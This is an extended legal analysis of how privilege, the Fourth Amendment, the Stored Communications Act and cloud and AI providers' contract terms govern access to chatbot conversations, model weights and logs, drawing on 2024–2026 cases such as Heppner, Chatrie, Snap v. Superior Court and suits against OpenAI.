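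Attorney–client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. Judge Rakoff held that Claude is not a lawyer, which was enough to defeat the claim. He also held that the exchanges were not confidential. In its privacy policy at the time, Anthropic told users that it collected their inputs and Claude's outputs, used them for training, and could disclose them to third parties, including government regulators. He found the purpose of the exchanges a closer question but ruled against Heppner on that too. Work-product protection, which covers material prepared for litigation, failed because Heppner had acted on his own rather than for his lawyers. A New York state judge has since protected a user's ChatGPT records as work product in a private lawsuit, according to The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026).

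Heppner's loss does not mean the police could have obtained his chats from Anthropic without a warrant. Privilege lets a person withhold evidence even when the police have a valid warrant, and courts keep it narrow because it hides relevant facts from them. The Fourth Amendment controls how the government gets evidence, and it covers much that is not privileged, including letters to friends and a phone's location. Privilege is also easier to lose. A client who shows a lawyer's letter to a neighbour usually waives it, but the police still need a warrant to take the letter from the client's house. The FBI had a warrant for Heppner's home and he did not challenge it, so Judge Rakoff had no Fourth Amendment question to decide.

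Some of the language in the Heppner ruling will still be useful to prosecutors. The judge wrote that Heppner could have had no "reasonable expectation of confidentiality", which sounds like the Fourth Amendment test. He also quoted the January 2026 order in the newspapers' copyright case, which described ChatGPT conversations as ones that users "voluntarily disclosed" and that OpenAI keeps in the normal course of its business. That is close to the wording of *Miller*. But the copyright dispute was about evidence in a civil case, and the judge there still recognised users' privacy interests. The ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that he approved earlier rulings that had balanced those interests against the relevance of the documents. The Heppner ruling and the January order both came before *Chatrie*, in which the majority found an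 expectation of privacy even though, as Alito pointed out, Google had told users that it might share their location with law enforcement.

In a second New York prosecution, the defendant raised privilege while the AI company still held the chats. *Former Goldman Sachs Casino Fraudster Moves to Quash OpenAI Subpoena Citing Privilege* (Lee, 2026) covers the case of Richard Kim, a former chief executive charged with defrauding his company's investors. On 15 June 2026 his lawyers asked the court to quash the government's demand to OpenAI, arguing that it was too broad, covered the wrong dates and would expose his communications with them. Judge Lorna Schofield gave the government two days to respond and ordered OpenAI not to hand over anything until she had ruled. Lee's headline calls the demand a subpoena, but the judge's order calls it a warrant. If it was a warrant, *Chatrie* adds little,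 because the government had already done what that decision normally requires, but if it was a subpoena, Kim could argue that the Fourth Amendment required more.

Federal investigators have used warrants for ChatGPT conversations, and the Stored Communications Act has its own warrant rule. According to Stanford CIS, an affidavit supporting one such warrant appears to treat prompts and answers as the contents of stored communications, although the agent may have copied the wording from a template written for email.

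### Everyone who typed a phrase

The government already knew who Kim was, but the police in *Kurtz* and *Seymour* had no suspect and asked Google to find one. The same could happen with chatbots. Levenson reports that Florida prosecutors allege a man charged with murdering two students asked ChatGPT, days before they went missing, about putting a human in a black garbage bag and throwing it in a dumpster. If police had found a body before they had a suspect, they might have asked OpenAI to identify everyone who had typed something similar. The list could include the killer, but also crime novelists and people who had just watched a film.

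In 2023, while investigating the pipe bombs planted near the Democratic and Republican headquarters in Washington before the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021, the Justice Department demanded that Google identify hundreds of people who had searched for the two buildings. Google had complied with earlier warrants in the investigation but resisted this demand as "grossly overbroad". Bloomberg Government's *Google's Secret Warrant Fight Over DOJ Pipe Bomb Probe Revealed* (2026) recounts the dispute, which stayed secret until a court unsealed the records.

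When the police ask for everyone who typed a phrase, they lack probable cause for most of the people affected, and they may not know that the culprit used the service. Chatrie argued that the first step of his warrant was a general warrant, the open-ended authority to search that the Fourth Amendment was meant to abolish. The Supreme Court left that argument to the Fourth Circuit. Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Sotomayor, thought the second and third steps were invalid because the police chose for themselves whose data to examine more closely. The police had first asked for expanded data and account details on all 19 users, and narrowed the request only because Google insisted. Of the nine people whose movements they then examined, three had travelled to or from places such as homes, a school and a hospital.

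To find everyone who typed a given phrase, a chatbot company has to search every user's conversations. In Gorsuch's view, the search in *Chatrie* began when the government made Google go through its records, before any officer saw a result. The majority did not say whether it agreed. If a court applied Gorsuch's view to chatbots, a demand that OpenAI identify everyone who had typed a phrase would be a search of millions of people.

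Few of those people could object. Someone on the list who is never charged has no trial at which to ask a court to exclude the evidence, and a defendant cannot assert other people's rights. Alito made the second point about the church inside the Chatrie geofence. In practice, the company may be the only party able to challenge the demand in time. Stanford CIS asks whether OpenAI would do so when a gag order bars it from telling users, or when the prompts concern a protest or an abortion.

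### A developer's weights and logs

AI companies that rent machines are customers too, and the detective might ask the host for a developer's weights instead of the patient's chat. Weights reveal almost nothing about anyone's private life, whereas *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* both rely heavily on how much location data reveals. A court that required sensitive personal information, as Laperruque and Ringrose suggest, might therefore apply *Miller* to the developer. But Kagan's examples of things that users regard as their own included documents, and the emails in *Warshak* came from a business. Companies also have Fourth Amendment rights, although the Supreme Court allows warrantless inspections in some closely regulated industries.

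The developer has a stronger ownership claim than Chatrie because it created the file and forbids others to copy it, so Gorsuch would probably be quick to call the weights its effects. Whether the developer has shared the weights is a harder question, and depends on its arrangement with the host. A developer that stores weights on a rented server uses the host only for storage and computing power. One that supplies them to a service like Amazon Bedrock wants the host to run them for paying customers, and a prosecutor could say that this is sharing "in the normal sense". The developer would reply, citing Gorsuch's valet example, that permission to use something for one purpose is not permission to give it away.

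Logs differ in who wrote them and what they record. The logs that a developer's software writes during a training run are the developer's documents, even if they sit on the host's disks. The host's records of how many chips the developer rented, when and for how much are ordinary business records, and *Miller* probably still covers them, though they may show a government roughly how large a training run was. An AI agent's log may record the emails, purchases and appointments it handled for a user. The user would then have the stronger privacy claim, even though the developer's software wrote the log and the host stores it.

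## Whose consent does the Stored Communications Act require?

The Fourth Amendment restrains only the government, so it would not stop the host from giving the patient's conversation to her former husband's lawyer or to a newspaper. The Stored Communications Act (SCA) can stop such disclosures, because it prohibits the companies that hold the data from disclosing the content of stored communications to anyone, with some exceptions. One exception specifies whose consent allows disclosure.

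Congress passed the Act in 1986, before the web existed. Legislators had in mind email, electronic bulletin boards and businesses that sent their records to a remote computer for processing. The Senate committee's report mentioned hospitals that kept medical files in outside data banks. Courts now have to apply the Act's 1986 categories to chatbots.

### Messages and storage

An electronic communication service (ECS) lets its users send or receive messages, as an email company does. A remote computing service (RCS) offers the public computer storage or processing, as a cloud host does. A company can be both or neither, and when it is both, courts usually ask which service it was providing for the message in dispute. JetBlue gave millions of passenger records to a company working on a Pentagon contract, and in 2005 a federal court in New York dismissed SCA claims against the airline because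 selling tickets through a website did not make it an ECS or an RCS. The clinic is probably neither as well, since it sells medical care and only uses a website to reach its patients.

An ECS provider may not knowingly disclose the contents of a communication in "electronic storage", which under the Act means temporary storage on the way to the recipient or storage for backup. The Act bars an RCS provider from disclosing the contents of what it stores or processes for a subscriber only if the provider's own right to look at the data is limited. Both rules apply only to services offered to the public, so they do not cover an employer's in-house system.

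The RCS rule fits saved chatbot conversations better than the ECS rule does. A chatbot resembles an ECS in that its users send and receive text, but a saved conversation is not waiting for delivery, and "backup" is an awkward description of the copy the user goes back to. The RCS rule covers text that a subscriber sends in and text "created by means of computer processing" of what she sent, and the latter fairly describes a model's answer.

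Under 18 U.S.C. § 2702(b)(3), a provider may disclose the content of a communication with the lawful consent of "the originator or an addressee or intended recipient" of the communication, or of "the subscriber in the case of remote computing service". One consent is enough, so either party to an email exchange can agree to release all of it, and the other cannot prevent it.

Whether an account holder can consent may therefore depend on the kind of service. In *Quon v. Arch Wireless* (2008), a California city had bought text pagers for its police officers, and the pager company gave the city transcripts of a sergeant's messages. The Ninth Circuit held that the company was an ECS provider, so it needed consent from a sender or recipient of the messages, and the city was only the subscriber. If the court had classed the company as an RCS provider, the city's consent would have been enough.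 A business that pays for a chatbot for its staff or clients would face the same question.

Consent under this clause permits a disclosure but does not compel it. If the patient signs a form for the detective, the host may hand over her conversation or insist on a warrant. Section 2702 also has exceptions that do not depend on anyone's consent, including those for emergencies and for protecting the provider's own property.

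Logs have much weaker protection. The Act restricts disclosure of non-content records only when the recipient is a government, so a provider may give them to "any person other than a governmental entity" without anyone's consent. Under the SCA, the host could sell an insurer a list of the times when the clinic's assistant was used, although the host's contracts or health-privacy law might forbid that. For governments, consent does compel disclosure, because section 2703 lets officials require the records once the customer or subscriber agrees.

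Section 2703 also sets out what officials need when nobody agrees:

- For a customer's name, address, session times, network address and means of payment, a subpoena is enough.
- For other non-content records they need at least a court order based on "specific and articulable facts", a weaker standard than probable cause. Police in *Carpenter* had used such orders.
- For content in electronic storage for 180 days or less they need a warrant.
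- For older content, and for content that an RCS provider holds, the text of the Act also allows a subpoena or court order if the government notifies the subscriber.

After *Warshak*, police cannot safely rely on the last of these rules for email, and OpenAI's policy is to require a warrant for content of any age. Only governments can use Section 2703, so it doesn't help civil litigants or criminal defendants seeking evidence for their own trials.

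A user can sue a provider that breaks these rules, unless the provider relied in good faith on a court order. But the Act does not let a defendant keep the evidence out of court, so the patient would still need the Fourth Amendment to do that.

### Can anyone communicate with a machine?

The ban protects the contents of communications. According to Pfefferkorn, the surveillance-law specialists Rick Salgado and Stephanie Pell argue from the Act's legislative history that a search query or an AI prompt is a communication even though no other person sends or receives it. They also argue that AI companies are at least remote computing service (RCS) providers.

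Pfefferkorn reaches the same conclusion from court decisions. For more than twenty years, courts have treated the data exchanged between a browser and a website's server as electronic communications, even with no person at the other end. They have disagreed about which parts count as contents, but have included search queries and text entered in online forms. Pfefferkorn considers both prompts and answers to be clearly contents, since the definition covers any information about a communication's "substance, purport, or meaning".

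In an October 2026 case, parents who had used the Seattle Children's Hospital website complained that a tracking tool had sent their searches, such as "depression", to Meta. Washington's privacy law protects communications "between two or more individuals", and the state's Supreme Court held that a parent and a corporation's automated system did not meet that requirement. According to Mondaq's *Tracking Pixels On Automated Website Held Not To Violate Washington Privacy Act* (2026), the court declined to follow rulings under the federal Wiretap Act because that statute differs significantly. The SCA takes its definitions from the Wiretap Act, whose definition of an electronic communication does not mention individuals. The decision therefore gives little support for excluding chats from the SCA, though a chatbot user in Washington could lose under the state law.

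Other parts of a session may be mere records. In September 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed wiretapping claims against Universal Music, holding that full web addresses, session data and device information were not contents under a state law. Mondaq's *California District Court Draws Critical Line Between Browsing Data And “Contents”* (2026) notes that neither plaintiff claimed to have typed anything into a search bar or sent a message. On the same approach, the patient's sentence about her brother is content, but the record of her browser opening the assistant at 9.40 is not. An AI agent's log can contain both, and a provider would have to separate the text of an email the agent wrote from the time it was sent.

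The federal government's view is harder to establish. In 2025 an agent of Homeland Security Investigations in Portland, Maine, obtained the first publicly known federal warrant for ChatGPT prompts. He did not know who the suspect was and sought the account behind particular exchanges. His affidavit cited section 2703's provisions on electronic storage, remote computing and non-content records together, so it is unclear whether he considered OpenAI an ECS provider, an RCS provider or both. Pfefferkorn thinks it reasonable to treat the affidavit as a concession that the Act covers AI companies, though she allows that the agent may have used his template for email warrants without consulting Washington.

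Her caution is justified. In *People v. Jargowsky*, a detective cited the SCA in warrant applications for business records, and the prosecution later admitted that the SCA did not apply. Colorado's Court of Appeals upheld the warrants anyway in September 2026 because state law authorised them (Colorado Politics, *Appeals court confirms Colorado judges can compel electronic records*, 2026). Investigators often face no consequences for citing the wrong statute, so a citation is weak evidence of official policy.

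Pfefferkorn finds some further support in a warrant that the FBI served on xAI for a known suspect's prompts to its chatbot, Grok. The warrant is sealed, so its legal basis is unknown. Federal investigators chose a warrant in both cases, but the Fourth Amendment could explain that choice just as well as the SCA. Under its published policy, which is looser than OpenAI's, xAI asks for "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant".

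### Is the AI company the recipient?

If a patient types her symptoms directly into ChatGPT, she is the originator of the message. The Act does not define "intended recipient", and a lawyer could argue that OpenAI is one because she wrote to its system and the system replied.

The web-tracking cases offer some support. In 2001 a federal court in New York dismissed SCA claims against DoubleClick, an advertising company that collected information about people's visits to other companies' websites. The court held that visitors intended their communications for the websites, which could therefore authorise DoubleClick's access without asking the visitors. If a court treated OpenAI the same way, OpenAI could consent by itself to the release of any user's prompts to anyone who asked, without an emergency, a warrant or a clause in its privacy policy. It might also count as the originator of the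 answers, which often repeat enough of a question to reveal it.

The opposing argument is that a provider cannot be the recipient of the data it holds for others. The ban on disclosure by RCS providers covers content received "by means of electronic transmission" from a subscriber, and every RCS provider receives its customers' data that way. If receiving the data gave the provider the power to consent, the ban would bind no provider, and Congress would have had no reason to add the subscriber to the list of people who can consent. On this reading, only the user, or a business that holds the account, can consent to the release of a chat.

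This second argument seems the better one, and for a host it is close to conclusive, because nobody who uses the clinic's assistant is writing to the cloud company. An AI company is a harder case because the conversation is its product. But the data processors of 1986 also did more than store data. A firm sent them its payroll figures, and they did the calculations and returned the results. The DoubleClick decision also gives an AI company only limited support, because the court treated the websites as users of the internet, not as providers of storage or messaging. It therefore did not decide whether one company could be both provider and recipient of the same message.

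A court could also accept that OpenAI is the recipient and conclude that it is therefore not a provider, as with JetBlue. The user would then lose the Act's protection and have to rely on OpenAI's promises to her, though she would still have the Fourth Amendment against the police.

### Snap v. Superior Court

The Act protects remotely stored data only if the provider holds it "solely for the purpose of providing storage or computer processing services" to the subscriber and "is not authorized to access" the contents in order to provide any other service. In 1986 this described an ordinary data processor, but many online companies now take the right to use their customers' content for advertising, research or new products.

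A San Diego murder case has tested the condition. Prosecutors accuse Adrian Pina of shooting his brother Samuel dead in December 2021. Pina's lawyers wanted to show that Samuel was violent. The police had given them the contents of Samuel's phone, which included videos of fights, and Samuel's girlfriend testified that she had posted on Snapchat a picture of him with a gun. The lawyers subpoenaed Snap, which runs Snapchat, and Meta, which runs Facebook and Instagram, for two years of Samuel's posts and messages.

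Both companies replied that the SCA forbade them to comply. They told the trial judge that they would have obeyed a search warrant for the same material, but a defendant cannot get a search warrant. The prosecutor could have applied for one but declined, calling the request a "fishing expedition". Samuel's consent would have let the companies comply, but he was dead.

In *Snap, Inc. v. The Superior Court of San Diego County* (2024), the California Court of Appeal sided with Pina. Snap's terms let it review users' content "at any time and for any reason" and use it to improve its services and develop new ones. Meta did not dispute that it analysed users' communications, including private messages, and shared information about them with advertisers. The three judges held that, because of these practices, neither company stored messages solely for its users, so the RCS rule did not apply. They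 held that the ECS rule did not apply either, reasoning that messages kept for profit as well as for delivery and backup are no longer in "electronic storage", though the statute's text gives this holding less support.

The judges did not think their ruling exposed everyone's messages. The companies' contracts with their users still bound them, and California law generally requires the police to get a warrant for private communications regardless of the SCA. The judges also cited Tani Cantil-Sakauye, who as the state's chief justice had raised the issue in an earlier case and doubted that a company known for giving away its users' messages would survive in the market. The trial judge was to receive Samuel's messages first and decide what Pina could see.

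Snap read the condition differently, arguing that the word "solely" matters only where the user has not given the provider wider access, so a company with wide access stays under the ban. The court answered that this made little sense because it would give the firmest protection to people who had agreed to the most intrusion. Snap's warning about consequences is more persuasive. Under the court's reading, users would lose the Act's protection if their provider read content to catch abuse.

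Two years later, *Chatrie* gave the companies another argument. The Court of Appeal had reasoned that users who let a company use their content lack the expectation of privacy that Congress meant to protect. In *Chatrie*, however, Google's commercial use of location records did not defeat its users' expectation of privacy. *Chatrie* is a constitutional ruling, so a judge who thinks the SCA's text is plain can ignore it, but it weakens the claim that the result in Pina's case matches what users expect.

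Privacy groups objected at once. The Electronic Frontier Foundation wrote that the opinion "dangerously weakens" one of the few federal privacy laws. The ACLU of Northern California's *Request for Depublication* (2024) asked the California Supreme Court to remove the opinion's value as precedent, and the group later filed a brief supporting the companies. Law students at the University of Colorado wrote another brief for the Wikimedia Foundation and organisations from Pakistan, India, Canada and elsewhere (Yamada, *TLPC Files Amicus Brief in a California Case With Global Privacy Implications*).

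Pina's lawyers respond that if the companies are right, nobody could subpoena a document in the cloud that would be available if it were in a safety deposit box (quoted in MLex, *Snap, Meta can't shield information because it's digital*, 2025). That overstates the difficulty, since the Act does not stop anyone from subpoenaing the document's owner, but the difficulty is real when the owner is dead.

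NACDL, the defence lawyers' association, proposed a narrower way to help defendants. Its *Snap v. Pina* (2025) argues that the Act does not create an unqualified privilege against giving evidence, so a court could enforce a defendant's subpoena without deciding that Snap and Meta fall outside the Act. Pina would get his evidence, and the Act would still stop the companies from freely giving out users' messages. But none of the nine exceptions Congress wrote into section 2702(b) mentions a defendant's subpoena.

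The California Supreme Court agreed to review the case in September 2024. GMSR's *Snap, Inc. v. Superior Court*, an appellate law firm's entry on the case, still listed no argument or decision in July 2026, a year and a half after the parties finished their briefs, and the case still appears to be undecided. The court's oldest unargued case outside the death-penalty docket had been waiting even longer, more than three and a half years by September, according to At the Lectern's *The court’s docket still has some old undecided cases* (2026). While review is pending, the Court of Appeal's opinion binds no other court, although judges may cite it as persuasive.

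### Companies that train on chats and hosts that may not look

The Court of Appeal's reasoning about Snap applies at least as strongly to an AI company that trains its models on users' conversations, because the company keeps the chats both to answer the user and to build a product for other people. Under that reasoning, the privacy policy that counted against Heppner would probably have taken his chats with Claude outside the Act too. Nobody's consent would then matter under it. The company could comply with a litigant's subpoena or volunteer the chats to a private investigator without breaking federal communications law, though volunteering them might well break its contract. The user would also lose the right to sue under the Act.

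Protection could vary between users of the same chatbot because the condition depends on what the provider is authorised to do. A user who opts out of training might regain protection. Business accounts, whose contracts often rule out training, would be better protected than free ones. A company that reserves a right to use the chats would be outside the Act even if it never used them.

Reading chats for safety is harder to classify than training on them. The statute refers to access for the purpose of "providing any services" other than storage or processing, and a host that checks for abuse is protecting itself, not providing a further service to its customer. But the Court of Appeal wrote of companies using content for "their own business purposes", which is broad enough to include such checks. If other courts adopted that wording, the patient's protection could depend on which model the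 software firm chose. The review mode that AWS requires for Claude Fable 5 might take AWS's copy of the patient's words outside the Act. With Claude Opus 4.8, AWS would have no copy to disclose.

A host that only stores the software firm's database, under a contract that forbids its staff to open it, easily meets the condition, so it cannot disclose the database without the consent of someone on the list. The statutory word is "authorized". Although the opinion refers in places to the companies' "ability" to access content, the companies' terms in Pina's case also gave them permission. Most hosts have engineers who could technically read a customer's files, so if ability alone counted, the Act would protect little beyond data for which the customer keeps the encryption key, and section 2703's rules on remote storage would govern almost nothing.

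### The clinic and the storage account

In this example, the host stores the assistant's chat history for the software firm and is not allowed to read it. The detective, the former husband's lawyer and a newspaper ask the host for the patient's conversation. The table shows whose consent would let the host release it under the SCA.

| Party | Position under the consent clause | Can it consent? |
|---|---|---|
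| Patient | Originator of her messages and addressee of the replies | Yes |
| Clinic | Intended recipient, if she was writing to the clinic | Probably |
| Software firm | Subscriber of the host's remote computing service | Yes |
| Host | Provider | No, unless receiving data makes a provider its recipient |
| AI company | None, since it never received the message | No |
| Brother | None, though the message describes him | No |

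The software firm, which the patient has probably never heard of, can agree to release her words to a newspaper, and the SCA would not prevent it. The chain of health-privacy contracts protects her by limiting what the firm may permit. If the outsider is the detective, the patient can also argue that the firm had no authority under the Fourth Amendment to consent for her, a question the SCA does not settle.

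Her legal power to consent is clear, but her consent may be difficult to use. The host sees one account, in the software firm's name, and may be unable to tell which of many thousands of conversations is hers or whether the person signing the consent form is the person who typed. It would probably refer the detective to the firm or the clinic.

The brother can neither consent nor object. This would be true even if the patient had pasted one of his text messages into the chat, because he was the originator of that message but she sent the prompt.

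The log of when she used the assistant falls under the weaker rule for non-content records. The host may give it to the former husband's lawyer without anyone's consent, unless a contract or another law forbids it. To give it to the detective voluntarily, the host needs the consent of its "customer or subscriber", which is the software firm, not the patient.

Model weights fit the Act fairly well. The federal definition of an electronic communication includes any transfer of data by wire, so a developer that uploads a weights file to a rented storage account has sent one, and the host holds its contents for a subscriber. If a developer trains a model on the host's machines, or a customer fine-tunes one there, the weights are data "created by means of computer processing" of what the developer or customer sent in. In each case the account holder is both originator and subscriber, so the host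 needs its consent to show the file to anyone, whether a rival or a government safety institute. The host does not need consent from the people who wrote the training data, because they did not send the file.

The SCA fits less well when a host runs the weights for other people. Under an arrangement like Amazon Bedrock's, the host uses its copy to sell answers to its own customers, so it is hard to argue that it holds the file solely to provide storage or processing to the developer. The SCA may then not apply, in which case the contract would determine who can see the weights. A developer that posts its weights for anyone to download has in effect already consented. The House committee's report on the Act gave the example of a subscriber who posts a message on a public bulletin board, and the California Supreme Court has applied the same reasoning to public Facebook posts.

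When the government tries to compel a host to hand over data, the Act's older rules may matter more for privately stored weights than for chats. The Act's text lets officials obtain content from a remote computing service (RCS) provider with a subpoena if they notify the subscriber. *Warshak* ruled out that route for email, but courts have yet to decide how far a company has a comparable privacy interest in model weights.

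## What do contracts and terms of service let a provider permit?

Under the Stored Communications Act, the host may give an insurer the clinic's access log, and the software firm may release the patient's words to a newspaper. If anything prevents these disclosures, it will probably be a contract or a health-privacy rule. Contracts also affect the constitutional questions. The Seventh Circuit relied on Dropbox's terms to find that a customer had consented to a search, and Justice Gorsuch relied on Google's terms in treating location records as Chatrie's property.

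A cloud host has a customer agreement with each business that rents its machines. An AI company, or a platform that resells its models, has business terms for firms that build products on those models. Someone who uses a chatbot at home accepts consumer terms. A patient who has only used her clinic's website has accepted none of these agreements.

### Three levels of terms

Amazon's cloud and Anthropic's models provide an example of each. The AWS customer agreement (AWS, 2026), last updated on 1 June, sets general rules for whatever customers store or run. AWS has separate rules on abuse detection for Bedrock, its model-rental service. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) took effect on 8 October 2025, and its privacy policy on 12 January 2026.

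| Terms | When may the company look at content? | When may it pass content on? |
|---|---|---|
| AWS customer agreement, clause 1.4 (June 2026) | To run the service, or to obey the law or a binding order | To obey the law or a binding order |
| AWS abuse-detection rules for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 (October 2026) | Staff may review traffic that a classifier flags | Never to the model's developer; apparent child abuse images may go to the authorities |
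| Anthropic's consumer terms and privacy policy (2025 and 2026) | For safety review, and for training unless the user opts out | On several grounds, including a good-faith belief that disclosure is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm |

A user's opt-out from training does not cover every chat. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks such policies, Anthropic's policy still allows training on chats that are flagged for safety review or that the user submits as feedback.

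AWS defines a customer's content as anything that the customer or its end users send to AWS through the customer's account, plus anything they compute from it. The patient's message and the assistant's answer are therefore the software firm's content, and so are the weights of any model the firm trains on AWS's machines. Under clause 6.1, AWS gets no rights in this content except to use it to provide the service. In clause 6.2, the customer guarantees that it or its licensors own all of the content, so the software firm's guarantee covers the patient's description of her dizziness.

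Clause 1.4 lets an AWS engineer open a file to keep the service working, but it doesn't let AWS give the file to a detective who merely asks. AWS promises to wait for a legal requirement or a binding order, whereas Dropbox's terms covered mere government requests. The AWS agreement also reserves the right to close an account immediately to comply with "requests of governmental entities". A government could therefore get an account closed with a request that would not be enough to get the files in it.

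Under clause 11.7, neither party is the other's agent or "has the authority to bind the other". Companies use this standard clause to avoid being mistaken for partners, but it could matter in a criminal case. A prosecutor who cited *Young* to argue that a host may consent for its customer would be relying on a contract that denies the host that power. A court might decide, as Kerr argues, that private contracts can't settle the point. But if a shipping label can enlarge a company's authority, a customer agreement should be able to limit it.

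The promise in clause 1.4 covers only content. Names, email addresses and billing details fall under AWS's separate privacy notice, so the contract gives less protection to the kind of records that the Stored Communications Act also protects least. AWS can change the agreement by posting a new version, which customers accept by continuing to use the service. Its terms for individual services override the main agreement where the two conflict.

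### A promise that changed in a month

As of 3 June 2026, AWS told Bedrock customers that its abuse detection was fully automated, with no human review of prompts or answers, and that it neither stored them nor shared them with the models' developers. But it reserved the right to share statistics from its classifiers. Claude Fable 5 arrived on Bedrock that month, but customers could use it only in the data-sharing mode, which AWS has since declared obsolete. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic would keep the prompts and answers for 30 days and have people review them.

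By October AWS had taken over the review. Customers who qualify for the Enterprise Frontier Safeguards programme are exempt from retention until the end of 2026. After that, AWS plans to let them supply their own encryption keys and storage for the retained material.

Developers may also misunderstand a setting called "store". AWS warns that data may be kept even when the setting is off, because some models retain a copy for safety review that the customer cannot retrieve. The software firm might then truthfully tell a court that it has no copy of the patient's conversation, even though AWS still holds one and could be ordered to produce it.

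Companies that buy directly from Anthropic face a similar exception. Section F of Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* lets Anthropic designate "Covered Models", for which it may retain and review a customer's prompts and the model's answers, even if it has promised that customer zero retention. A customer can also switch on a "Development Partner Mode", which allows Anthropic to train on its data. Anthropic's main business contract otherwise forbids such training, according to ConductAtlas. If other courts adopt the business-use theory from Pina's case, these settings may also determine whether federal law protects the chats.

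### People who never signed

A patient who found out that the assistant used Claude might look up Anthropic's privacy policy, but it would not cover her. ConductAtlas has compared two versions of the policy, and both exclude content that Anthropic handles for business customers. One gives the example of an app that runs on Claude behind the scenes, and refers people to the business's own policies. She would have to read the clinic's policy, and possibly the software firm's.

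She could not rely on AWS's promises either, because under clause 11.11 the agreement creates no rights for anyone who is not a party to it. If an AWS engineer gave her conversation to her former husband's lawyer, the software firm could bring a claim for breach of contract. An American customer would normally have to take that claim to arbitration, and clause 9.2 caps most damages at what the customer paid for the service over the previous twelve months. The patient would have to sue under a statute such as the Stored Communications Act or under general privacy law, and her brother would have even fewer options.

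No contract can block a valid warrant or court order, because a private promise of confidentiality is no defence to one. AWS's agreement has an express exception for them, but they would be enforceable without it. A contract can require the provider to tell its customer about a demand, so that the customer can challenge it. AWS promises such notice in clause 1.4 unless the law or an order forbids it. Under the agreement's general rules on notices, AWS may send an email to the address on the account, and the customer is treated as having received it even if nobody did.

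That notice would go to the software firm. AWS's agreement does not require the firm to tell the clinic, or the clinic to tell the patient, so each step depends on another contract. The firm may have to reimburse AWS for the time its staff and lawyers spend answering a subpoena in a dispute over how the firm or its users used the service. To avoid that expense, a small firm might prefer to hand over the conversation itself.

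### Secrecy orders

Section 2705(b) of the Stored Communications Act lets a judge forbid a provider from telling anyone about a warrant, court order or subpoena. The judge must have reason to believe that notice would endanger someone, lead a suspect to flee, destroy evidence or intimidate witnesses, or otherwise seriously jeopardise the investigation. The Act sets no maximum duration.

In 2016 Microsoft sued the Justice Department over orders that barred it from telling customers when the government sought their data. It had received nearly 2,600 of these orders in eighteen months, and about two thirds had no end date. Microsoft dropped the suit in 2017 after the department told prosecutors to request orders lasting a year or less in most cases. That year the department also advised prosecutors to seek a company's data from the company itself rather than from its cloud host, unless doing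 so would compromise the investigation.

A provider that objects to a secrecy order may still have to hand over the data while its challenge is pending. In January 2023 the special counsel Jack Smith obtained a warrant for Donald Trump's Twitter account, along with an order that barred the company from telling him about it for 180 days. Twitter withheld the records while it challenged the order on free-speech grounds. It lost, and the D.C. Circuit upheld a $350,000 penalty for the delay. Because of the secrecy order, Trump had no chance to object before prosecutors received the records.

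The effect on hosted chats would be greater, because the person under investigation is often several contracts away from the company that receives the warrant. If a judge barred the host from disclosing the warrant, the software firm, the clinic and the patient would not learn of the search. The Act does not require officials who use a warrant to notify the subscriber. The patient might find out only if prosecutors charged her and had to disclose their evidence.

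### Does "I agree" mean consent to disclosure?

In May 2026 Amargo Couture, a ChatGPT user, sued OpenAI in federal court on behalf of herself and other users. Her lawyers' *Class Action Complaint* (Bursor & Fisher, 2026) accuses OpenAI of disclosing information about users' queries to Meta and Google through code that those companies supply to websites. One such piece of code, the Meta Pixel, reports visitors' actions to Meta so that advertisers can target them.

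According to Couture, a question typed into ChatGPT, such as her lawyers' example "Who won the Superbowl in 2005?", becomes the title of the browser tab, and the Pixel sends that title to Meta. If the user has logged in to Facebook in the same browser, she says, cookies sent with the title identify the user's account. Google allegedly also receives information about the query, along with a scrambled version of the user's email address that Couture's lawyers say it can match to its own records. Couture says she asked ChatGPT about her health and finances. Her complaint describes the disclosure of query topics, not whole conversations.

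OpenAI argues that Couture consented because its terms and privacy policy "expressly inform users" that it may disclose prompts to third parties, according to the filing quoted in MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026). MLex's *OpenAI moves to dismiss amended US claims over alleged wiretapping* (2026) reports that OpenAI also says she accepted the terms of Facebook and Google, which describe those companies' data practices.

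Couture rewrote her complaint after OpenAI first moved to dismiss it. The new version quotes the company's marketing, including a report that called ChatGPT a "healthcare ally" consulted by 40 million people a day. OpenAI replied that its policies make no exception for health or budgeting questions, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI asks a judge to toss an amended ChatGPT privacy suit* (2026). Judge Marilyn Huff does not appear to have ruled on the new motion.

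Her answer may differ between the federal and state claims. The federal Wiretap Act generally allows an interception if one party to the communication consents, unless the purpose is to commit a crime or a civil wrong. If OpenAI is a party to its users' chats, it could argue that its own consent is enough. California law requires the consent of every party, so the state claims depend more on what Couture agreed to.

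Other judges in California have reached different results in 2026:

- On 13 November a judge dismissed a suit against Meta by customers of Wisp, an online seller of prescription medicines. National Law Review's *TERMS AND CONDITIONS APPLY* (2026) explains that they had formally admitted accepting Meta's terms, which disclosed that Meta collects purchase information from other websites.
- In June another judge declined to throw out claims against an online pharmacy on the ground of consent, so far as they concerned personal health information, as Mealey's' *Judge Partly Denies Online Pharmacy’s Motion To Dismiss Wiretap, CIPA Claims* (2026) reports.
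- In August xAI failed to move a Grok user's privacy suit to Texas. Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says* reports the judge's finding that Grok's sign-up and chat screens gave no reasonably conspicuous notice of the company's terms.

The xAI ruling was about where the case should be heard, but a company that failed to show users its terms would also struggle to prove that they had agreed to disclosure. *As Companies Monetize AI, Courts Will Weigh In* (Batt, 2026) describes a suit against the AI search company Perplexity in which the plaintiff alleges that the landing page had no link to any terms and that Perplexity sent Meta and Google complete transcripts of users' messages, even in its "Incognito" mode.

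Even a user who saw the terms may not have agreed to a particular disclosure. In *Calhoun v. Google* (2024), which binds Judge Huff, the Ninth Circuit held that a court must ask whether a reasonable user reading the company's disclosures would think she was consenting to the disputed practice. OpenAI's policy allows it to send prompts to vendors and service providers. A reasonable user might take that to mean the companies that run its servers, and might not expect a question about her debts to reach Meta with her Facebook identity attached. OpenAI's best response is that websites routinely send data to analytics and advertising companies, and that users of Facebook and Google have repeatedly accepted this.

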